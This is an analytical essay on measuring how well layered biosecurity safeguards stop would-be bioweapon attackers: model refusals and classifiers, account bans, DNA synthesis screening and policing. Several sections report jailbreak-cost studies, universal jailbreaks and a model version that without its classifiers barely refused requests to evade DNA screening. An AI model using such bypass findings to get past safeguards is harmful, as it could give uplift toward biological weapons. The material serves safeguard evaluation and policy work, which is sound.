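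A model can also score well on a refusal test despite an obvious gap in its safeguards. According to the AI Lab Watch post, xAI reported in 2025 that its model answered none of the harmful requests in a test, and 1% of them with a jailbreak. Yet the model did not refuse direct requests about making a nerve agent. The post acknowledges that xAI may have kept its safeguards narrow on purpose.

The refusal rate also depends on which version of a model the tester uses, even when the versions share the same weights. GPT-Rosalind-6, which OpenAI offers only to approved organisations for work in biology, has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, the company's main model. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that on one set of questions about biological risk, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% and GPT-6 Astra 29.2%. The previous Rosalind model refused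 1.8%. OpenAI deliberately relaxed the refusals for customers it had vetted, so the lower rates aren't necessarily a failure.

Refusal rates also change after a model's release. SecureBio found that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* takes this as evidence that companies keep modifying the safeguards around their models. SecureBio has since begun to test models from ten developers regularly. Most scores hardly changed between early October and early November 2026, but the share of benign prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%.

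A new model can be easier to jailbreak than the one it replaces. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries after seeing "regressions in jailbreak resistance". A refusal rate therefore describes one version of a model on the date it was tested.

### What a fall in blocks means

Figures from live traffic avoid the problem of artificial prompts, but a company doesn't know which of the users it blocked meant harm. In August 2026, Anthropic reduced blocks on biology requests to its Claude Fable 5 model by about 85%. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, explains that the company wanted fewer false positives (blocks on harmless requests) and continued to bar risky work in fields such as virology. Later that year, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug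 hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that in early testing, Fable 5.2 produced about 40% fewer biology blocks and about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the new version's safeguards are as robust as the old one's.

That may well be true, but the number of blocks can't show it. Suppose users send a million biology requests, and 60 come from people who want a weapon. The classifier blocks 10,000 requests, including 50 of those 60. The company then loosens it, and blocks fall by 85% to 1,500. If all the newly allowed requests are harmless, 10 of the 60 dangerous ones still get through, or 17%. If 25 of the newly allowed requests are dangerous, 35 get through, or 58%. The company would report the same 85% fall either way. To tell the two cases apart, it would have to attack both versions of the safeguards and compare the results.

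When Fable blocks a request, Anthropic has another model respond instead, with Opus 5 handling biology and Opus 4.8 handling cybersecurity. That model may also refuse, or it may give some help. The safety case that counts the attacker's time can allow for partial help, but a chained estimate counts the request as either stopped or not.

A block rate covers only the requests that a classifier checks, so it could not have revealed the gap in Anthropic's contractor traffic that The Next Web reported.

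### The cost of getting through

Other tests measure how much effort it takes to defeat the safeguards. Testers may record hours of expert work, or the company may offer a bounty for a universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues, testing for the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated the cost in dollars. They tried 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 expert-guided ones on each of four leading models. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one of five areas of misuse.

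On the weakest model, finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost about \$58. That figure applies only to an attacker who already has the researchers' toolkit, so it isn't what a novice would pay. On the same model, 6% of the random jailbreaks were universal, compared with 77% of the expert-guided ones. This gap is some of the best available evidence that a single pass rate can hide large differences in skill between attackers, although a random search is only a rough stand-in for a novice.

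Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for two of the models. This is encouraging, but the pass rate could still be above zero. If one random jailbreak in 1,000 worked, a test of 1,000 would find none 37% of the time. The paper therefore gives only a lower bound on the cost for these models. It also leaves out attacks that adjust to the model's responses, which can be more powerful.

An unclaimed bounty is even harder to interpret. It shows that no participant reported a working jailbreak, but someone may have found one and kept it or sold it elsewhere. An analyst would also need to know how many people tried and for how long.

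The hours and dollars needed to bypass safeguards can be used to estimate the share of attackers stopped only when combined with an estimate of how much effort real attackers would make. In the safety case, that estimate has to come from experts.

### From requests to people

A chained estimate counts people, so even a perfect record of attackers' requests would not be enough. Suppose 100 people send ten harmful requests each, and the company blocks 82% of the 1,000 requests. The 180 answered requests could all come from 18 people, or they could include at least one from each of the 100 people. The share of people who get past the refusals could therefore be anywhere from 18% to 100%.

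A company could narrow this range from its own logs. Among the accounts it judges to have misused the model, it could count how many received at least one useful answer before it acted against them. That figure would be much closer to a pass rate than any block rate is, though it would still leave out people whose misuse the company never noticed.

### One safeguard hiding another

The running example treats refusals and classifiers as one barrier, but they can fail separately, so it is worth testing them separately. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio gave several versions of the model requests for help with evading DNA order screening. Versions with all the production safeguards refused every request. An early version without the classifiers refused only 2.1%, whereas earlier OpenAI models had refused every request under the same conditions.

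SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers. The public release followed on 17 November 2026.

Anyone testing only the complete product would have measured a 100% refusal rate both before and after the repair. The repair mattered for people who could get past the classifiers, or for whom OpenAI had switched the classifiers off under a trusted-access scheme. Without it, the model's own refusals would have stopped almost none of their attempts at this task. Their pass rate at the second safeguard, in the exact rule for chaining barriers, would have been about 98% instead of zero.

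Tests have also found stacked model safeguards to be weaker than their individual results suggest. In the *CivicShield* simulation, for example, one filter caught almost nothing that another had missed.

### A common standard for biology

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* in June 2026. The report argues that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work, compare them between companies, or decide how much stronger they should become as models improve. It makes seven recommendations under four principles.

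| Recommendations | What companies would do | What this would add to a chained estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2: comparability | Report results on shared benchmarks by type of biological risk, with false positives; report in a standard way how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how the model then performs | Comparable refusal rates and bypass costs, and a measure of the help available after a bypass |
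| 3: deployment | Assess the safeguards separately for each major way of offering the model | A pass rate for each route to the model |
| 4–5: change over time | Say how requirements rise as the model gives more biological uplift; report how they reassess safeguards after new findings | Rates that stay up to date |
| 6–7: legitimate science | Give vetted researchers trusted access, with extra oversight if the model refuses them less | A clearer idea of who faces weaker refusals, but no rate |

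The first three recommendations would help most in supplying the missing inputs. If companies used the same benchmark, differences in refusal rates would be more likely to come from the safeguards than from the choice of prompts. Separate results for each deployment would show differences like the one between GPT-Rosalind-6 and GPT-6 Astra. Reports on how a model performs after a bypass would help estimate harm, because some jailbreaks might make the model's answers worse.

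The results would still come from test prompts and hired testers, so an analyst would have to judge how closely these resemble real attackers. The recommendations also do little to help measure the second barrier. GovAI says that current evaluations focus on the model and leave out access controls and monitoring after release.

The report outlines a preliminary framework to begin closing that gap, with questions about all the safeguards around a model. It also sketches composite "safeguard levels", which would indicate whether a deployment is adequately protected against different kinds of attacker. Separating the attackers is an improvement, since averaging novices and skilled attackers together caused most of the error in the two-group example. But a level is a grade, which an analyst can't multiply by a supplier's pass rate. Whoever combines the separate results into a level also has to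 decide how often the safeguards fail together, as with a chained estimate.

### Bans without a denominator

Account enforcement depends more on human judgement. According to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), classifiers block a narrow class of dangerous content in real time, while a separate team monitors activity on all of the company's models for signs of misuse and decides when to act. In July 2025, the Frontier Model Forum found that some of its member firms, but not all, had committed to such monitoring in their safety frameworks.

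Companies do disclose individual cases. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* mentions two from Anthropic in September 2026. The company said it had blocked scientists from using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and had disrupted an Iran-linked group that wanted help choosing targets among US naval forces. Business Today's *OpenAI's GPT 5 was labelled a high risk AI model*, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes ChatGPT users who asked about biological weapons and poisons. OpenAI's systems blocked most requests, but some users received step-by-step answers. OpenAI suspended the accounts after it identified the misuse.

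These cases show that enforcement happens. In the ChatGPT case, though, some users already had their answers when they were suspended, and they kept what they had learned. For a chained estimate, a company would have to separate the bans that came before any useful help from those that came after.

An exact total of bans would not give a pass rate either. Suppose a company bans 400 accounts in a year because their users tried to build biological weapons, and every ban is justified. The company caught 80% of such accounts if it missed 100 others, but only 10% if it missed 3,600. A rise in bans from one year to the next could mean better detection, more misuse, or more mistakes.

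An AI company could estimate how much misuse it misses with a method biologists use to count animals. They catch two samples from a population and estimate its size from how many animals appear in both. The company could compare its own bans with tips from outside. If tips identify 50 misused accounts, and the company had already banned 20 of them, it seems to catch 40% of misuse. If it has banned 400 accounts in total, there would be about 1,000 misused accounts. This works only if the tips are independent of the company's own detection. If both mainly find careless people and miss the same careful ones, the true total is higher.

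#### People who come back

The second missing number is the share of banned people who return with a new account. Let $b$ be the chance that the company bans an account before its user gets enough help, and $s$ the chance that a banned person opens another. If each new account faces the same odds, then

$$\text{pass rate} = \frac{1-b}{1-bs} \qquad\qquad \text{bans per person} = \frac{b}{1-bs}$$

In the running example, account enforcement stops 55% of attackers. If 55% is really the chance of banning each account, the results for 1,000 attackers are:

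| Banned people who return each time | Attackers who get past enforcement | Total bans |
|---|---|---|
| None | 450 | 550 |
| 50% | 621 | 759 |
| 80% | 804 | 982 |

When banned people return, the barrier gets weaker but the number of bans rises, because the company keeps banning the same people. A reader who saw the total go from 550 to 982 might conclude that enforcement had improved. An 80% return rate raises the share of attempts that get past all four barriers from 1.6% to 2.8%.

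Companies can only partly measure the rate at which banned users return, because they recognise only those they can link to an old account. Testers could help by trying to open new accounts after a ban, as in the safety case.

#### Cases that reach the police

The third missing number is the share of serious cases that a company refers to the police. A banned person can still try another model or work without AI, while a referral may lead to an investigation that ends the attempt. Two companies with the same number of bans could therefore provide very different protection. The total number of referrals would help, but an analyst would also need to know how many serious cases the company decided not to refer and what the police did with those it referred.

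### One detector behind two barriers

Multiplying the pass rates for refusals and bans might mislead even if both rates are accurate, because both barriers can depend on the same detector. Suppose a company blocks every request that a classifier flags as dangerous, and its staff ban users who collect too many flags. If the classifier misses a dangerous request, the company neither blocks it nor counts it towards a ban.

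In the running example, refusals stop 82% of attackers and account enforcement stops 55%. If staff can ban only users the classifier has flagged, the 55% are all among the 82% whom refusals already stop. The other 18% get their answers and keep their accounts. So 18% of attackers pass both barriers, instead of the 8.1% expected if the barriers were independent, and 3.5% pass all four instead of 1.6%. Bans still help by limiting how often a flagged user can retry.

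This is the extreme case, and staff who look at an account's whole history can do better. They may also have evidence that the classifier never uses, such as a tip or a link to a banned account. If they find 30% of the attackers whom the classifier missed, the share passing both barriers falls from 18% to 12.6%. But this only works if staff also review accounts that the classifier didn't flag. Otherwise, the two barriers are dependent again. The Frontier Model Forum warns that it is difficult to identify suspicious patterns accurately without invading users' privacy or flagging harmless research.

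Because refusals and bans rely on the same detector, a company that loosens its classifier to reduce false positives for biologists may also lose flags that its enforcement team would have used. It can avoid this by setting a lower threshold for recording a request than for blocking it, so that a mildly suspicious request gets an answer but still goes on the account's record. The number of blocks could then fall by 85% without any loss of evidence for bans. An analyst who knows only the number of blocks can't tell whether a company has set two thresholds.

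An AI company can measure the dependence between refusals and bans without waiting for real attackers. It could hire testers with ordinary accounts, keep their identities from the enforcement team, and count how many get their answers and still have an account at the end. If 18% get answers and 45% keep their accounts, we would expect 8.1% to do both under independence. A result near 18% would mean that bans stop almost none of the attackers who get past the refusals, while a result below 8.1% would mean that getting past the refusals tends to make a ban more likely. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it checks at each stage whether its combined protections are sufficient, and a count like this would be direct evidence for that judgement.

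## Supplier screening, policing and the missing joint data

An AI company runs the first two barriers itself, so it can test them together, but no single organisation could do the same for supplier screening and policing. According to the Institute for Progress, about 200 companies make gene-length DNA. They work in many countries, as do the police forces and intelligence services that might investigate a plot. The running example uses invented pass rates of 27% for suppliers and 72% for the police. An analyst has to break each one down into its components before replacing it.

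### What a supplier's pass rate combines

A supplier stops a dangerous order only if it screens orders, its software flags this one, and someone then refuses to ship it:

$$P(\text{stopped}) = c \times d \times f$$

Here $c$ is the chance that the order goes to a supplier that screens, $d$ is the chance that the supplier's software flags it, and $f$ is the chance that the flag leads to a refusal.

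Two well-known figures, 80% for the share of the market that screens and 97% for detection, don't quite measure the first two factors in the formula, and neither includes $f$. If we use them anyway and assume that every flag leads to a refusal, suppliers would stop 0.80 × 0.97, or 78%, of dangerous orders. To get the running example's 73%, 94% of flags would have to end in refusal.

#### Coverage

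The 80% usually refers to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members are often said to hold about 80% of the world market. Members promise to check both orders and customers, but membership is voluntary, as Ben Stewart points out in *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*. The 80% is also a share of sales, and the share of companies could be much smaller. If the members were 40 of the 200 suppliers, the other 160 would not have made that promise, though some of them might screen anyway.

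The Institute for Progress's 80% figure is a target. It wants more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030. Readers who confuse this with the other 80% figure might think the target has already been met.

#### Detection

The 97% comes from Wittmann and colleagues, who tested whether screening tools could detect dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned to look unfamiliar. At first, some tools could not do this reliably. Developers updated the tools during the project, and they then detected, on average, 97% of the variants that computer models rated as more likely to keep working like the original proteins.

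This is a good result on a hard test, but it isn't a detection rate for all dangerous orders. It is an average over several tools, and a buyer faces only the tool their supplier uses. If three tools caught everything and a fourth caught 88%, the average would be 97%, but dangerous orders screened by the fourth tool would get through four times as often as the average implies.

The test also started from proteins already known to be dangerous. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* notes that the main US list of regulated agents and toxins has only 63 entries, and export controls bring the total to about 150. Software that compares orders with such a list may miss a threat that isn't on it. Suppliers also use different databases, because no government has yet issued a standard that is detailed enough.

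Results of this kind also go out of date quickly. The Institute for Progress says the redesigned sequences came from AI tools of about 2023. More reassuringly, it adds that a few harmless proteins that researchers redesigned in a similar way didn't reliably keep their function. But by November 2026, Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds work on screening, was less confident. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that AI agents may have made many current screening procedures inadequate without further updates. They also no longer consider gene-length screening sufficient by itself.

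#### Follow-up

After software flags an order, someone has to decide whether the customer is dangerous or a legitimate buyer, such as a vaccine researcher. Ben Stewart writes that screening produces many false positives, which need expensive human review. If a million orders include ten dangerous ones, and the software flags 97% of the dangerous orders and 1% of the harmless ones, reviewers receive about 10,000 flags, of which only about one in a thousand is for a dangerous order. If they wrongly clear a tenth of the dangerous orders they review, suppliers stop 70% of all dangerous orders instead of 78%, even though coverage and detection haven't changed.

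The Institute for Progress cites a study in which checking a customer cost \$14.04 with a human reviewer and \$1.18 with help from AI. The AI-assisted checks were at least as accurate. Cheaper checks would make it easier for small suppliers to follow up every flag, but the study doesn't show how often suppliers refuse to ship after a flag.

### Buyers who choose their supplier

A more basic problem with the 78% figure is that it assumes attackers choose suppliers at random, in proportion to market share. An attacker who knows of a supplier that doesn't screen can order there, in which case neither the 80% nor the 97% applies.

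If attackers who can't tell the suppliers apart choose at random, and every flag leads to a refusal, the result depends heavily on how many know where to go:

| Attackers who can find a supplier that doesn't screen | Dangerous orders stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 78% |
| One in four | 58% |
| Half | 39% |
| Nine in ten | 8% |
| All | 0% |

Better software hardly helps. When half of attackers can choose, perfect detection would raise the share stopped only from 39% to 40%.

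Attackers who can choose a supplier that doesn't screen are probably also the ones who got past the earlier barriers. In the two-group example, skilled attackers are 10% of all attackers but 69% of those who get past both refusals and account enforcement. If all the skilled attackers can find a supplier that doesn't screen and none of the novices can, screening stops 70% of attackers in general but only 24% of those who got past the earlier barriers.

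#### Is one weak supplier enough?

ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* argues that a single underregulated supplier can defeat screening for everyone. The Institute for Progress rejects this weakest-link view, arguing that an attacker who can't tell which suppliers screen risks being reported to the police each time they place an order.

It compares screening with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that lets police track stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities that introduced LoJack, although fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which cars to avoid. The comparison works only as long as buyers can't tell which suppliers screen. ChinaTalk describes the last row of the table and the Institute describes the first, so they disagree mainly about what attackers know.

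To support its target, the Institute worked with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande on a model of a buyer who may give up before trying, be arrested, find a supplier that doesn't screen, or try again after a refusal. In the model, patchy screening achieves almost nothing, but the benefit rises quickly once more than 50 to 60% of suppliers screen. The published account leaves out the inputs, although readers can ask for the model. The authors work for Sentinel Bio, which has a stake in the policy.

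A simplified calculation gives a similar pattern. Take a buyer who orders from random suppliers until one ships or the police intervene. Write $s$ for the chance that a supplier stops an order and $q$ for the chance that a stopped order ends the whole attempt. If each order has the same chances, the formula for banned users who open new accounts applies here too:

$$P(\text{gets the DNA}) = \frac{1-s}{1-s(1-q)}$$

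With 97% detection and an even chance that a stopped order ends the attempt, raising coverage from 10% to 20% lowers the buyer's chance of eventual success from 95% to 89%. Raising it from 80% to 90% lowers the chance from 37% to 23%. Each extra supplier that screens helps more than the last, because the buyer has to risk more orders to find a supplier that doesn't screen.

Much of the protection here depends on the police. At 80% coverage, if only a tenth of stopped orders end the attempt, the buyer succeeds 74% of the time instead of 37%. If none do, a buyer with unlimited patience eventually succeeds. Stopping 78% of orders therefore protects much less than it appears to if nobody reports the refusals.

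### Test purchases

A test purchase avoids estimating the three factors separately, since the tester sees whether the DNA arrives. In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described an authorised test in which several commercial suppliers sent them fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. The Institute for Progress report also describes ordering a short fragment of the Ebola genome, which the supplier delivered to a shared office without asking any questions.

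Those purchases prove that dangerous orders can get through, but they don't show how often attackers would succeed. Testers choose which suppliers to try and how to present themselves, and their results can differ greatly depending on whether they count suppliers equally or weight them by sales. If ten large suppliers with 80% of the market refused an order and thirty small ones with the other 20% shipped it, the failure rate would be 75% by number of suppliers but 20% by market share, and an attacker who knew which suppliers would ship the order could still get it.

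The Institute for Progress mentions a 2025 test with similarly worrying results, though others disputed its method. It says that unpublished studies, including two from 2023 and 2024, support the general finding that current screening can't reliably stop determined buyers. The researchers withheld these results to avoid exposing particular weaknesses or revealing which suppliers screen. Their caution is reasonable, but it means outsiders can't check the claim or estimate a pass rate from it.

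### The law in late 2026

The United States has moved from voluntary guidance towards enforceable rules, though not yet for everyone. On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. According to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), verify their customers, report flagged orders, and keep records for at least eight years.

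The policy replaces a 2024 framework that let suppliers vouch for themselves. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software and the suppliers, and maintain a common list of dangerous sequences. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect only in October 2027, and NIST's duties depend on funding.

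This will help with detection and follow-up, but it may do less for coverage. Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from anyone, and a would-be attacker is less likely than a university biologist to have a federal grant. Certified suppliers may extend the protection by choosing to screen all their customers, but NTI points out that nothing requires them to. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report based on coverage in Science, describes another gap, raised by Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University. The policy applies to new benchtop machines, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, but not to the many already in use.

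Certification also creates a problem for the LoJack argument. Researchers need to know which suppliers are certified, but attackers could use a public list to avoid those suppliers. The Institute for Progress had warned against such lists a few months earlier. A law covering every supplier in the country would prevent this problem, at least for domestic orders.

Two bills could lead to mandatory screening. National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) describes S. 3741, which would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make gene synthesis companies screen both orders and customers. The House bill, H.R. 10197, was introduced on 31 August and referred to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). In mid-November, NTI was still urging the sponsors to merge the bills so that a law could pass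 early in the next Congress. Mandatory screening has unusually broad support. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed a letter in favour of it, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

The European Commission proposed its Biotech Act in late 2025, but it had not yet become law. The Institute for Progress describes synthesis screening as a core security provision in an otherwise mostly deregulatory package. An Austrian parliamentary committee was still debating the proposal on 7 October 2026, according to OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026). EU governments agreed a position on a related directive in June, but Mondaq's *Council Of The EU Agrees On Mandate On Measures To Advance Biotechnology* shows that the directive dealt with genetically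 modified microorganisms and donated organs.

Even if both pass, laws that cover only American and European suppliers would leave a large gap. The United States has 25% of gene-length suppliers and the EU 11%, for a total of 36%, well below the 50 to 60% at which coverage starts to bring benefits in the Institute's model. Adding China's 33% would bring the total to 69%. Voluntary screening elsewhere adds to this coverage. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) argues that American conditions for market access may also spread screening abroad without a treaty. The Institute knows of at least one German supplier that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants.

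### What foiled plots leave out

Analysts can check supplier screening with test purchases, but for policing they mostly have to rely on the plots that police stopped and the attacks they didn't. Court records often show how an investigation began. Police discover many terrorist plots in ordinary ways, such as through a call from a worried relative, an informant's report, or an investigation into a different crime.

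The American record on biological threats looks even less systematic. Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* argues that the country's successes owe more to luck than to design, and that unlicensed laboratories have operated until someone found them by accident. In 2023, for example, officials in Reedley, California, discovered an unauthorised laboratory that held samples labelled as Ebola, malaria and HIV. The article is commentary rather than a study of plots, and an illegal laboratory isn't necessarily making weapons. But if many discoveries do depend on chance, there may be other laboratories that nobody has found, and the known cases don't show how many.

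Dividing foiled plots by all known plots would give a misleading interdiction probability. Suppose police stop 28 of 100 serious attempts, as in the running example, and 12 end in an attack. The other 60 collapse unnoticed because the plotters quarrel, lose interest or can't make the weapon work. The public record then contains only 40 plots, so police seem to stop 70% rather than 28%.

Even 28% may be too high for a chained estimate of successful attacks. Some of the people police arrest would never have succeeded, particularly if an undercover officer supplied most of the plan. If only three of the 28 foiled plots would have led to an attack, police stopped three of the 15 viable plots, or 20%.

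Abandoned plots can also bias the rate in the other direction. If half of the 60 plotters who gave up quit because they feared arrest, policing stopped far more plotters than it arrested. An analyst would have to know why people quit, which is hard to learn because few people admit to a plot that nobody discovered.

Police records contain many people who bragged online or recruited the wrong accomplice, so a study of foiled plots mainly shows how careless people get caught. Chance discoveries may be a partial exception, because a skilled attacker can avoid informers more easily than accidents, such as a burst pipe that brings a building inspector to the door. If so, luck may be one of the few things at this barrier that is as likely to expose a skilled attacker as a novice.

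### Reports from companies to the police

Some arrests will begin with a report from an AI company or a DNA supplier. The 2024 framework already called for suppliers to report suspicious orders, and the new US policy makes this reporting more formal. According to NTI, verified screening services will also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, while suppliers will report any concerns they can't resolve. NIST will set common deadlines and procedures.

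The policy covers synthetic DNA and RNA, so it doesn't give AI companies a matching duty to report worrying conversations. Monrad and colleagues see reports to law enforcement as an increasingly crucial complement to refusals and access controls. In November 2026, they were still looking to develop ways to pass on such warnings.

A chained estimate can easily count these reports twice. In the running example, suppliers block 73 of 100 attackers who try to buy DNA, and police later arrest 28 of the 100. If the two barriers were independent, 19 attackers would get past both. But if 25 of the 28 arrests follow reports about orders that suppliers had already blocked, police stop only three of the 27 people who got their DNA, and 24 get through. The 25 arrests still help by preventing those people from placing another order. Analysts can include that benefit by lowering the number of retries in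 the estimate, as long as they don't also treat the arrests as independent protection.

An analyst could therefore learn fairly little from the total number of reports. A useful record would include whether the supplier shipped the order, how quickly the police responded, and whether the person tried again. The FBI may be able to assemble parts of this record once the policy is in force. Publishing even yearly totals for each outcome would provide the first systematic evidence about $f$, at least for suppliers that join the scheme.

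### Four unknowns

Even with better figures for each barrier, a chained estimate would have four gaps. The first is the number of serious attempts, which an analyst needs to turn the residual risk per attempt into a chance of at least one success. Counts of blocks and bans don't provide this number, because they include curious students, researchers and people who would never have gone further.

Analysts also don't know how skill and persistence vary among people who make serious attempts, so they can't tell whether the real world is closer to the running example or the two-group example.

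These records also don't show where people go after a block. An AI company that stops 82 of 100 attackers will record 82 successes. If half of those 82 then get the same help from another company's unguarded model, 59 of the 100 have received it, and the refusals have stopped only 41. Neither company can detect this from its own logs, because neither can tell that a user who left one service is the same person who joined the other.

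The last gap is joint data, which would track the same attempt from the first request to the AI model through to the police, or at least across two neighbouring barriers. Researchers need such data to replace standalone rates with conditional ones.

### Possible sources of joint data

Authorised exercises, shared incident records and near-miss reports could each supply part of the missing joint data, but all of them face obstacles that funding alone won't remove.

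| Source | Legal obstacles | Privacy obstacles | Security obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end exercises | Testers need permission to order controlled sequences and to mislead suppliers and police | Testers can consent, but an investigation may also draw in their contacts | The results show which routes work |
| Shared incident records | Data-protection law, customer contracts and the secrecy of investigations limit sharing | Most people with a flag on their record are innocent | A central database would be valuable to hackers and spies |
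| Near-miss reports | A company may be admitting a breach or inviting a lawsuit | Rare cases can identify people even without names | Each report describes a weakness |

#### Following testers through all four barriers

In an end-to-end exercise, a tester would ask an AI model for help, try to avoid an account ban, order DNA, and wait to see whether the police investigated. The organisers would make sure that no tester received anything dangerous.

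One exercise with 100 testers could probably show whether the simple product was badly wrong, provided the testers resemble the attackers in the two-group example. The chance that at least five of them get past every barrier is 84% if the true residual is 7.1%, but only 2% if it is 1.6%.

But it would provide little data on the police, because at the running example's rates only about two of the 100 testers would get that far. Organisers could record each block and then let the tester continue, much as the testers in Clymer and colleagues' safety case keep their accounts after a recorded ban. If the model refused a tester, the organisers would supply the answer and the tester would go on to the supplier. Every tester would then meet every barrier, and the organisers could count how often different barriers fail together. But a tester who was given the answer may behave differently from someone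 who worked for it.

The choice of testers matters even more. If they are all experienced professionals, the exercise can't reveal the dependence that comes from differences in skill, however many take part. Organisers should recruit both novices and experts and publish each group's results separately. An analyst could then combine the results in whatever proportions seem realistic. The mix of real attackers would still be unknown, but readers could at least see what the analyst assumed about it.

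Policing would be the hardest part to test. Officers who chase an invented plot have less time for real ones, and an armed arrest could injure someone. If senior officers know about the exercise, they can prevent these harms, but they may also change how their staff respond. A safer first step would be to test suppliers together with the reporting system, and stop once a report reaches the person who should handle it. NIST's planned tests of suppliers could provide a legal basis for such a test if the FBI took part.

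#### Linking records of real people

Shared records would cover real attackers. An AI company could check whether a banned user had later ordered DNA, and a supplier could check whether a suspicious customer had lost an AI account. The Institute for Progress describes two developments that might help. One is a credential that researchers could use with both DNA suppliers and AI companies, which might also reveal suspicious activity across them. The other is an early effort to build a clearinghouse that compares orders across suppliers.

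Companies could limit the loss of privacy by sharing only serious cases, or by comparing coded identifiers so that no company sees another's full customer list. An innocent scientist might still lose access to several services because of one company's mistake, and would need a way to appeal.

Linked records would also miss people who use different names at different barriers, and skilled attackers are more likely to do so. In the two-group example, 360 novices and 810 skilled attackers get past the first two barriers, and suppliers let through 68% of them. If investigators can link the records of 80% of those novices but only 10% of the skilled attackers, the pass rate among linked cases is about 35%. That is closer to the true 68% than the standalone 27% is, but it still misses most of the dependence between barriers. A large database could give the 35% figure a narrow margin of error without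 correcting this bias.

#### Learning from near misses

A near miss is an attempt that gets past some barriers before another one stops it. Near misses should be much more common than successes. In the running example, 219 of 10,000 attempts get past the first three barriers, and the police stop 62 of them. Another 591 get past the AI company but fail at the supplier. Each case shows at least where one barrier failed and another worked.

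Analysts could compare the number of near misses reported at successive barriers. If suppliers often catch people who had obtained help from an AI model, the AI company's safeguards may be letting through more attackers than tests suggest. But suppliers would have to know that AI was involved, and most order forms don't include a question about it. Counts of near misses also exclude attempts that went undetected at every barrier, so a fall in reports could mean either fewer attempts or attackers who are better at avoiding detection.

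Civil aviation has shown that people will report their own mistakes if the rules protect them. American pilots can file confidential reports with a NASA-run system and, in many cases, avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation. Under the new DNA policy, by contrast, one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution, so a biosafety officer who discovers that a colleague bought from the wrong supplier has a strong reason not to report it.

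AI companies and suppliers could report incidents to a body that removes names and shares the lessons without passing honest mistakes to regulators. It would still need to tell the police about anyone who seemed dangerous, so it couldn't promise complete confidentiality. It would also have to publish less detail than the equivalent body in aviation. Reading about a confusing runway sign makes pilots safer, but a detailed account of how someone got past three barriers could help someone else get further.
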